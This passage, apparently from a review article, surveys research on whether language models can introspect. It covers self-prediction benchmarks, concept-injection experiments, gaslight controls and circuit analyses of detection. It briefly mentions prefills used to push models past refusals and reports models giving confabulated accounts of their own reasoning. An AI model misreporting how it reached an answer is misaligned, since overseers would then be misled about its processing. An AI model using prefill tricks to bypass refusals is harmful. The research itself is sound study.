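Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji", as it would when completing the sentence, and then use later layers to extract the "u". They didn't look inside the models to check this, but it fits their results well. GPT-4o can't run Llama's weights, so it can't simulate Llama. A simulation would also use whatever weights the model has now, which would explain why predictions follow a change in behaviour. A forward pass produces only the next token, so a model usually has to write the first word before it can work out the second.

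If this is right, the model does the original task and then answers a question about the result, without having to observe itself. Similarly, a person can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. They may be right and still be wrong about why the joke is funny. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that works this way has privileged access, but they think introspection requires more. Planted concepts offer a way to test for introspection.

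Claude 3.5 Haiku could predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 by working out the sum internally, and still give the false explanation that it had carried the one. Accurate self-prediction is therefore evidence that a model can report what it would do, but very little evidence that it can report how it would reach its answer.

### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

The models in these experiments needed thousands of training examples before they could predict their own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested for privileged access in models without this training. It used 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

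A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives researchers a direct measure of what it has learned about grammar. Take two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The cats are asleep" (S₁) and "The cats is asleep" (S₂). The model's direct preference is

direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the first sentence is 100 times as probable as the second, the value is about 4.6. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable. When they showed both sentences and asked for a choice, they measured the preference from the probabilities of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of presentation:

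prompted = average of [log P(answer that names S₁) − log P(answer that names S₂)]

If a model answers by consulting its own knowledge, its prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with another model's. Song and colleagues point out that a higher correlation isn't enough to show this, because similar models have similar preferences and a model is most similar to itself. They measured the similarity of each pair by correlating the two models' direct preferences, then checked whether a model paired with itself had an advantage beyond what similarity would predict. Some pairs were nearly identical models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

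They found no such advantage. On 294 sentence pairs that had caused some disagreement among the models, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers did not track its own probabilities significantly better than they tracked those of its near-twins or other members of its family. After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, the correlation within a model was slightly lower than expected. The largest models gave the same result.

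The models understood the questions, since they judged the sentences well above chance by both methods. In a second experiment, they had to choose the better next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct answer to make the models agree, which should have left more room for a model's own preferences to show, but there was still no extra advantage.

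This is a well-controlled null result, but the questions were about English, not about the model. Someone asked whether a sentence is grammatical can apply a rule from school without considering how they themselves speak. A model could likewise have access to its probabilities and not use them, because nobody asked what it would be likely to write. Some linguists treat a model's grammatical judgements as readings of its internal probabilities, and the result is therefore stronger evidence against that practice than against privileged access in general.

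### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

The same researchers and the philosopher Harvey Lederman proposed a stricter definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with any method that uses the same amount of computation or less.

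They illustrate the need for this with a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever causes the report, so the report meets the two basic conditions of accuracy and causal dependence. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as easily.

The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a model's weights and unlimited time could in principle work out anything about the model, so none of the model's knowledge of itself would be privileged. Under the definition, a model would introspect if it could report an internal setting that an outsider could discover only with a probe that takes a lot of computation.

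The temperature experiments in the same paper illustrate the definition better than they test the models. The models' accuracy was no better than chance, whether they judged their own sentences or another model's, so the experiments were unlikely to show any advantage in judging their own.

Taken literally, the definition also seems to exclude the self-predictions that Binder and colleagues measured, because it allows the outsider to prompt the model. Anyone who wants to know which country Llama would name next can simply ask Llama, which takes about as much computation as the hypothetical question and gives far better accuracy than 48.5 per cent. The paper nevertheless cites *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access. The outsider in *Looking Inward* may only study the model's past behaviour, whereas the definition lets the outsider run the model. Limiting the outsider to past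 behaviour suits situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, which are also where a self-prediction would be most useful.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, returned to self-prediction without special training. (The π is the usual symbol for a policy, the rule that determines how likely a model is to produce each output.) Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

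- predicting a particular word of an answer before writing it
- predicting how the model will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identifying which of several similar prompts produced a given text
- writing clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess it

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at predicting words, at 60.4 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest at identifying prompts, at 60.7 per cent. The clue game was too easy to distinguish between the models, which all scored above 90 per cent. Naphade and colleagues then had models predict one another and found that, on average, models predicted themselves better (p = 0.021).

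This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the other models had seen no examples of the behaviour they were predicting and might have done as well if they had. Each model was also compared with the average of several others, so it could beat that average without beating the best of them. Naphade and colleagues did not adjust for similarity between models, which was the main concern of Song and colleagues.

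The dilemmas gave the most interesting result. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. For each one, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the two options after reasoning step by step (p), the probabilities it gave immediately (p\*), and its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would conclude after reasoning (p′). They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

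KL(p ‖ q) = sum over both options of p × log(p / q)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50 per cent when it answers immediately and 80 per cent after reasoning, and it predicts that the reasoned figure will be 70 per cent. The divergence from the reasoned answer is about 0.19 for the immediate answer and 0.03 for the prediction. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

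To find a mechanism, they studied an open model, Qwen3-32B. In layer 60, the model spread its attention more evenly over the earlier text when asked for a prediction than when asked for an immediate answer, an effect they call attention diffusion. When they copied the more even pattern into the immediate-answer run, it reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the model's preference. They conjecture that spreading attention leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma.

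If so, the model may just be reasoning more carefully about the dilemma. The prompt's mention of a detailed, step-by-step process could by itself produce a more considered answer, without any knowledge of the model's own tendencies. The prompt is also longer than the one for the immediate answer, so attention may spread out because there is more text to cover. Asking the model what a different AI system would conclude after careful reasoning, in a prompt of the same length, would help separate these explanations.

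### Why the studies disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The studies differ in whether they trained the models to predict themselves, what the models had to predict, and which outside predictor they used for comparison.

Training seems to help a model predict its own behaviour, but not to make it better at this than another trained model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on almost 24,000 questions about whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, with the behaviours drawn largely from real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Qwen learned to answer such questions about itself, but Llama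 learned to answer them about Qwen equally well, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find an advantage with the same two models when the edit removed a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure why. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found no advantage with hints. Or models may have to learn the general patterns in a target's behaviour before any private information can improve their predictions, and this takes longer when the questions are varied.

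The task probably matters more. The advantage was largest when a model had to predict a feature of a short answer, which it could simulate in a single forward pass. To predict whether an edit would change a long response, it might have to simulate two long responses. A tendency that shows only across many situations is even harder to predict. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed their models the exact test questions, the correlation between the models' predictions of their own rates of behaviour and the measured rates was only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35.

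Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation. A model forms its answer to a single prompt within one forward pass, so training can connect a report to that answer, but no single pass contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many prompts. The recent models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better than smaller models at picking out their own tendencies.

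| Study | Training in self-prediction | What the model had to predict | Outsider | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | A feature of a short answer | A different model trained on the same examples | 13 to 17 points, but under 1 for GPT-3.5 |
| Song and colleagues | No | Nothing about itself directly: its judgements of sentences and words | Other models, including near-twins | None |
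| Naphade and colleagues | No | Words, decisions and prompts | Other models without training | Yes, on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | The effect of editing a prompt | A different model trained on the same examples | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No, in the main tests | Rates of behaviour across situations | Other models, and questions about AI in general | None detectable |

Whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour can depend on which outsider it is compared with. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B itself did, apparently because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. The outsider doesn't have to be a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models'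 own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well, because the labels reflected properties of the text that an outsider could also detect.

A near-twin of the model is a harder case. Binder and colleagues define introspection by comparison with a stronger model that has the first model's training data. In their experiments, the outside models had only examples of the first model's behaviour, which they assume is roughly equivalent to having its training data. A near-twin was trained on all the same data, so by this definition it is a better outsider than GPT-4o is for Llama. But it has also learned similar internal representations, so it could predict the first model by simulating itself. If it succeeded, the first model's knowledge of its own behaviour would not be unique, although that knowledge might still come from inside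 the network.

Lindsey thinks that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gives some support to this view, since models were better at explaining another model's features the more similar the two models were. Repeating the hypothetical questions with nearly identical models would show how much of the advantage comes from being the same model rather than a similar one.

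## Detecting a concept planted in the activations

Researchers can easily check a model's prediction about its behaviour by running the model and seeing what it does. To check a report about its current internal state, they first need to know what that state is. They can either measure the state the model is already in or put it into a state they have chosen. Measuring is less artificial, but the model may be able to work out the right answer from the prompt.

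### Why measuring a state is not enough

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, relied on measurement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and recorded its activations. They then scored each sentence by how far its activations pointed in a chosen direction:

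score = activations · direction

In some tests, the direction came from a probe trained to separate ethical violations from harmless acts. In others, it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations varied most. The researchers divided the scores into two groups, showed the model sentences labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. The model did considerably better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

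A model could pass the first test by noticing that one group of sentences describes bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new direction was still present in the activations, but it no longer matched anything a reader could see in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. On the principal components, their classifiers, which saw only the input, did at least as well as the model.

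They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to judge how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50 and 57 per cent.

These controls show that the models could have succeeded without access to their own states, but they don't show that the models lacked that access. The shuffled labels are the weaker control, because even a model with some access may struggle to learn an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples. Still, an experiment can't establish privileged access if the answer is available in the input.

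Planting a state in the activations avoids this problem. If an experimenter adds a vector for "bread" to the activations and leaves the prompt alone, nothing in the prompt points to bread. The experimenter knows the right answer in advance, and any systematic difference between answers with and without the vector must come from the vector. Singh and colleagues accept that this technique, called concept injection, meets the privileged-access condition by design.

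### Lindsey's procedure

Lindsey made most of his concept vectors as he did for the instruction to think about aquariums, by comparing a model's activations for one word with the average for other words. For a few vectors, he used pairs of prompts instead. For example, he made a vector for "all caps" by subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters.

He then added the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

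new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the network. The addition began just before the final question and continued at every token of the model's answer.

In the prompt, the user says they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. After a prewritten reply of "Ok", the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

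Lindsey asked the model whether there was a thought before asking what it was. If he had asked only the second question, the model might have begun "I am thinking about", and the vector might then have made "bread" the most likely next word. The answer would be correct, but the model would have registered nothing about its own state before saying the word. A vector for bread has no obvious tendency to favour "yes" over "no", so Lindsey argues that a correct "yes" requires a further step, in which the model recognises that something is there.

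Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a planted concept, name that concept or something close to it, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes answers in which the model inferred the concept from its own text, as any reader could. In one failure, the model denied detecting anything, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", noticed that this was odd and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

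### One trial in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In one success, Opus 4.1 immediately reported a thought about constellations and said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. Lindsey could verify the detection and the topic, but not the description of how it felt, which he thinks may be confabulated.

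None of the standard Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without a planted concept. The 20 per cent success rate is less precise, because Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Ten successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 33 per cent, and choosing the best of many combinations tends to inflate the result. Luck is still unlikely to explain the successes, because the model had to name the right concept and almost never claimed a detection when no concept was planted.

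Opus 4.1 detected planted concepts best when Lindsey added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, at a strength of 2 or 4. When the vector was too weak, the model usually denied noticing anything. When it was too strong, the concept took over the answer. With "vegetables" planted, one reply was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". In late layers, the vector sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

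Post-training also had a large effect. Base models often claimed to detect a concept when none had been planted, and none of them had more successes than false alarms. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the experiment, but among the others, general ability didn't predict success well. Lindsey ran these tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so they don't cover Anthropic's later models.

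He checked two less interesting explanations. The first was that the vectors made the model say "yes" to everything. He planted the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The second was that the vectors pushed the model to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it was the easiest way to do so. He therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the planted concept in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

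The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", planting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in only 2 of 50 replies. A user who doesn't already suspect a particular kind of disturbance would therefore learn little by asking.

### Separating a planted thought from text

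A planted vector might work by making the model misread its input, as if the text contained the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey gave models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and planted an unrelated concept only at the sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either to name the word it thought about while reading or to repeat the sentence.

Every model got both answers right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the planted concept could influence one answer while the sentence remained available for the other. Lindsey suggests that the two requests engage different attention heads, some that retrieve the text and others that retrieve more abstract information from later layers.

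This is good evidence that the vector doesn't simply replace the text. It is weaker evidence of introspection than a correct "yes" in the first experiment, because a tendency to say "bread" would be enough to answer the question about the word. The result also depended on the prompt. Removing the instruction to answer immediately substantially reduced the Opus models' performance.

### Disowning words put in the model's mouth

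Software that runs a language model can write part of the model's reply, called a prefill. People sometimes use prefills to get a model to continue a reply it would otherwise have refused to write, so it is useful for a model to detect words it did not generate.

Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the word an accident. It could have concluded this from the text alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence.

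He then repeated the test, but added the vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes claimed to have chosen "bread" deliberately. Adding a vector for a random other concept did not account for the drop, and adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word did not produce a similar one. The text was the same in every case, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

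The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. It peaked slightly over halfway through the network, at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities use different mechanisms. He suggests that the model disowns a prefill using attention heads that compare the word in the reply with the word the model had been preparing to produce. This comparison would be useful whether or not the model also represents the prepared word as its own intention.

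When the model accepted "bread" as its own word, its answer to "did you mean to say that?" drew on an earlier internal state, but the model also confabulated a reason why the sentence had brought the word to mind. In one case it then called the reason bizarre and withdrew it.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed a planted concept and named it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured noticing and naming separately and concluded that they rely on different mechanisms. They planted 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

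| Model | Noticed a planted thought, best layer | Named it correctly, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates are averages over several strengths and leave out incoherent replies, so they aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent. But both models detected a planted concept much more often than they could name it.

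The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had planted. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of the specific wrong concepts Qwen named, and it was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. If the models had partial information about the planted concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

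According to Lederman and Mahowald, the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content. They sometimes guess correctly because a planted vector makes its word more likely in any text the model writes. Three further experiments support this:

- They replaced the prefilled "Ok" with the planted word, so that the model could read it in the conversation. This improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection.
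- They removed the vector before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at middle and late layers Qwen mentioned the planted concept much less often.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before giving its guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the vector entered at layer 20, and after about 43 when it entered at layer 35.

The first experiment is weak evidence, because having a word in the text would help the model name the concept under almost any theory. The other two are harder to explain if the model knows the content as soon as it detects the disturbance. Lindsey had already said that the interesting step was noticing the thought, since a model steered by a vector tends to talk about the vector's concept anyway.

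Models may still have some information about which concept was planted. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a smaller Qwen model retains this information even when it answers that no concept was planted. Lederman and Mahowald reply that these signs may only reflect the vector's direct effect on the probability of the concept's word.

They also found a problem with detection itself. Like Lindsey, they saw little increase in "yes" answers to ordinary factual questions. But they also asked strange questions in the same style as the original prompt, such as whether the researcher had planted a thought in a different model. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" to this as often as it said it detected a thought planted in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands,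 and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

At some layers, Qwen claimed to have a planted thought more often than it answered "yes" to any of these questions, and Lederman and Mahowald take that difference as evidence of introspection. But not all of the 53.9 per cent can be evidence of introspection, because a planted vector also made Qwen more likely to agree with odd suggestions. Lindsey's factual questions could have missed the same tendency in Claude, since they didn't mention experiments on a model's mind.

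### A third kind of trial

In Lindsey's experiment, a model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations. A correct "yes" could therefore mean that the model detected the intervention, or only that it detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by making the model's state unusual through the prompt alone.

Singh and colleagues call their third kind of trial the "gaslight" condition. The prompt begins with a long list of lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, for example that everything is about apples and that it must mention apples in every response. The usual explanation of injected thoughts follows, but the researchers leave the activations unchanged.

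They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, first allowing only two answers, a planted thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported planted thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Gemma reported a planted thought on 10.9 per cent of the trials that had one, but on 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost always answered that nothing had happened.

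This alone could be a fault of the question, because a model that suspected the prompt had no way to say so. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama 3.1 70B still performed near chance with one version of the instructions, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a more conversational version, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Planted thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
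|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Planted a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model blamed the prompt for a planted concept almost as often as it identified the real cause. That is a fair judgement of its reliability, but the model was also more than twice as likely to report a planted thought when there was one as when there was only gaslight text, which it usually treated as normal. These figures don't fit a detector that responds equally to any irregularity. The results also varied widely between concepts, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from them either way.

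The gaslight text has a weakness as a control, because it orders the model to mention the concept. The instructions invite the model to name a concept only if it reports an intervention, so the model can follow the order by claiming a planted thought. Some of the false reports could therefore come from following instructions, not from mistaking one kind of disturbance for another. Lindsey guarded against a similar problem by letting the model talk about a concept even if it detected nothing.

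The layer where the vector is added may also matter. Singh and colleagues reported each model's results at the layer and strength where it detected planted concepts most accurately, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early passes through nearly the whole network, much as the vector for a word in the prompt does. It would be less surprising for a model to confuse such a vector with text than one added two-thirds of the way through, as in Claude.

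### Detecting a state without representing it as a state

Even a model that always told the two interventions apart might not be introspecting in Singh and colleagues' sense. They require second-order computation, such as representing that one of the model's own states is abnormal. They compare this computation to a program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values.

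Their example of a system that lacks this ability is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length, or norm, of a vector of activations exceeds a threshold. If h is the original vector and v is the addition, the new length follows from

|h + v|² = |h|² + 2(h · v) + |v|²

Suppose h has a length of 100, v has a length of 50, and the two are at right angles, so h · v is zero. Then h + v has a length of √12,500, or about 112. With a threshold of 110, the rule would report the change correctly, and it would give no false alarms as long as ordinary vectors were shorter than 110. Its reports would be accurate, would depend causally on the state, and wouldn't rely on any written text. But the rule only produces a sentence when the length is large, so it doesn't need to represent the activations as the model's own state.

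Lindsey reasoned that, given the question he asked, a model must recognise its own state to turn a vector for bread into a "yes". The threshold rule undermines this argument because it produces a "yes" without any such recognition. Lindsey himself proposes anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

However, a simple threshold on length explains Claude's results poorly. Lindsey also planted random vectors, and Opus 4.1 noticed none until they were as long as concept vectors at strength 8. Even then, it reported only 9 of 100. Direction therefore matters as well as length. A set of detectors, each sensitive to unusual activity along one familiar direction, would fit better. It would also fit his finding that reversed concept vectors were about as noticeable as normal ones at strength 4. Lindsey adds that the detectors would have to account for context, because what counts as normal activity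 depends on the prompt. They could still work without representing the model's states as states.

Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a stronger case. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it for something beyond the report, such as expressing less confidence in its answers. Finally, researchers should be able to separate the representation's supposed content from the cue that triggers it. In the threshold example, they could plant a concept and then shrink the altered vector back to its original length. The threshold rule would then fail to detect the change, but a representation of the intervention itself should still respond to it.

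Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the third kind of trial does not directly test second-order computation. A model could represent its own state correctly without knowing whether that state came from a planted vector or from the prompt, just as people can notice a tune in their head without knowing where they picked it up. So a model might fail the test even though it can introspect. It might also pass only because it has learned to recognise the typical effects of each intervention.

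Answering the question will probably require evidence from inside the networks. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 paper by Macar, Lindsey and others, as a first step. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the paper found that the ability to detect anomalies develops while a base model is being turned into a chatbot, and that naming the concept seems to rely on a separate process. These findings are consistent with the failure of Lindsey's base models and with the gap that Lederman and Mahowald found between noticing and naming.

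The critics could not run their tests on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Their results show that Lindsey's method can make a model appear to introspect for other reasons, but not that this happened in Opus 4.1. After a wider replication, Shiller (2026) argues in *LLM Introspection* that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could start by giving Claude the gaslight text and asking it about the cow.

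## Information a model holds about itself but does not report

When a model answers "no" after an experimenter has planted a concept in it, the change may have left no information the network could use, or the network may have registered the change and still produced a "no". The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the layers between the change and the answer to distinguish them. The distinction matters in practice because a better prompt might get the model to report the change, but only if the network registered it.

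Researchers who plant a vector in a model's activations can nearly always find a trace of it, because they know where to look. To show that the model holds the information in any interesting sense, they also need evidence that later layers have turned the trace into something relevant to the question, such as a leaning towards "yes".

### A "yes" that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found such a leaning in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model built for programming. They changed Lindsey's method by adding the vector only while the model processed the opening exchange, then removing it before asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The vector could then influence the answer only through information that attention retrieved from those earlier positions.

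When the model's reply was made to begin with "The answer is", the probability that the next word would be "yes" was 0.2 per cent without a planted concept and 0.3 per cent with one. Anyone who read only the answers would conclude that the model had not detected the concept.

They then looked at earlier layers with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. When the researchers had planted a concept, "yes" became more likely in the middle layers and less likely again in the final ones. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in two much larger models.

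The model's answers changed when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt. The document explained how a transformer can retrieve its earlier internal states, quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, and said that the model might have heard it couldn't introspect, "but this is incorrect". The probability of a "yes" answer after an injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while the false-positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

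In another test, the model had to say which concept the researchers had planted. It saw a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, such as cats, love and programming, along with the option of no injection, and had to answer with a number. A tendency to say "love" would therefore not directly produce the right answer. The researchers measured success in bits:

information = uncertainty about the model's choice − uncertainty that remains once we know the planted concept

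One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one concept out of nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is roughly like narrowing nine candidates to six without the document and to just over four with it.

These averages combine very different results for different concepts. With the document, the model gave the planted concept a probability of 99.7 per cent when it was "programming" and 95.6 per cent when it was "truth", but only 0.2 per cent when it was "bread". It also often favoured "programming" or "truth" when the researchers had planted something else. All these figures come from layer 62 of 64. Because the information drops sharply in the last two layers, the figures overstate what a user could learn from the model's answers.

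### Information or permission

The document may have helped the model find the relevant information, or it may have told the model that "yes" was an acceptable answer. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(rate of "yes" with a planted concept) − z(rate of "yes" without one)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 16 per cent about −1 and 84 per cent about +1. In the simplest model, a general readiness to say "yes" moves both terms by the same amount, so the difference does not change. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the published probabilities imply that the document raised sensitivity from about 0.1 to about 2, so it evidently did more than make the model more likely to say "yes".

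But the document may not have taught the model anything either. If the final layers suppress a leaning towards "yes", permission to say it would have most effect on the trials where there was a leaning to suppress. Two larger models also responded to the document quite differently. The accuracy figures here average the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers, so chance is 50 per cent:

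| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

In Llama, the document mostly made the model more willing to say "yes". The false-positive rate rose to 97 per cent, and the accuracy implies that the model said "yes" on only about 73 per cent of trials with a planted concept. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy was between 79 and 94 per cent with any document, even meaningless filler in mock Latin or a text about growing vegetables on a balcony, so information about introspection can't explain the result. The researchers added the vector to the text that included the documents, so a longer prompt may have left more traces for the model to retrieve.

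The wording of the question mattered too. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy ranged from 68 to 84 per cent, depending on the document. When they asked directly about an injected thought, it ranged from 42 to 70 per cent. They suggest that mentioning a model's internals may trigger a denial learned in post-training, which vaguer wording avoids. But the vaguer question is also easier, because an injected concept is salient and a model could answer correctly without detecting that anyone had interfered with it. The researchers accept that their evidence doesn't establish second-order computation.

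### Where the "no" comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, produces these answers. They planted 500 concepts at layer 37 and examined features, the same kind of unit Anthropic used to trace Haiku's sum.

They found features in later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no planted concept, and many of them also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers a question negatively. Other features, the evidence carriers, are concentrated just after the injection and become more active as the vector gets stronger. Some match the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. The evidence carriers suppress the gates:

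planted vector → evidence carriers become more active → gates become less active → the default "no" weakens

The intermediate step is necessary because the gates become less active whichever way the vector points. A feature that responded directly to the vector would become more active for one direction and less active for its reverse. If different evidence carriers respond to each direction, either set can suppress the gates.

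To test the gates, the researchers planted a concept and progressively reset these features to the values they have without an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model report a planted thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time, so the gates account for only part of the effect. The evidence carriers are harder to test because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and resetting only the top-ranked ones had little effect on detection.

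Macar and colleagues also checked whether vectors are detectable only because they resemble a general push towards "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and planted both the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, but both did in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

It isn't clear how general this circuit is. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three model families, whereas Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered in Gemma. It's also debatable whether detecting an internal change counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* says it does if the report meets the study's criteria, including that it isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.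 Singh and colleagues don't think detecting an anomaly is enough.

### What preference training adds

Base models lack this default "no". The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a planted thought on 42.3 per cent of trials without one, and about as often on trials with one. The main gate also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model than in the post-trained one.

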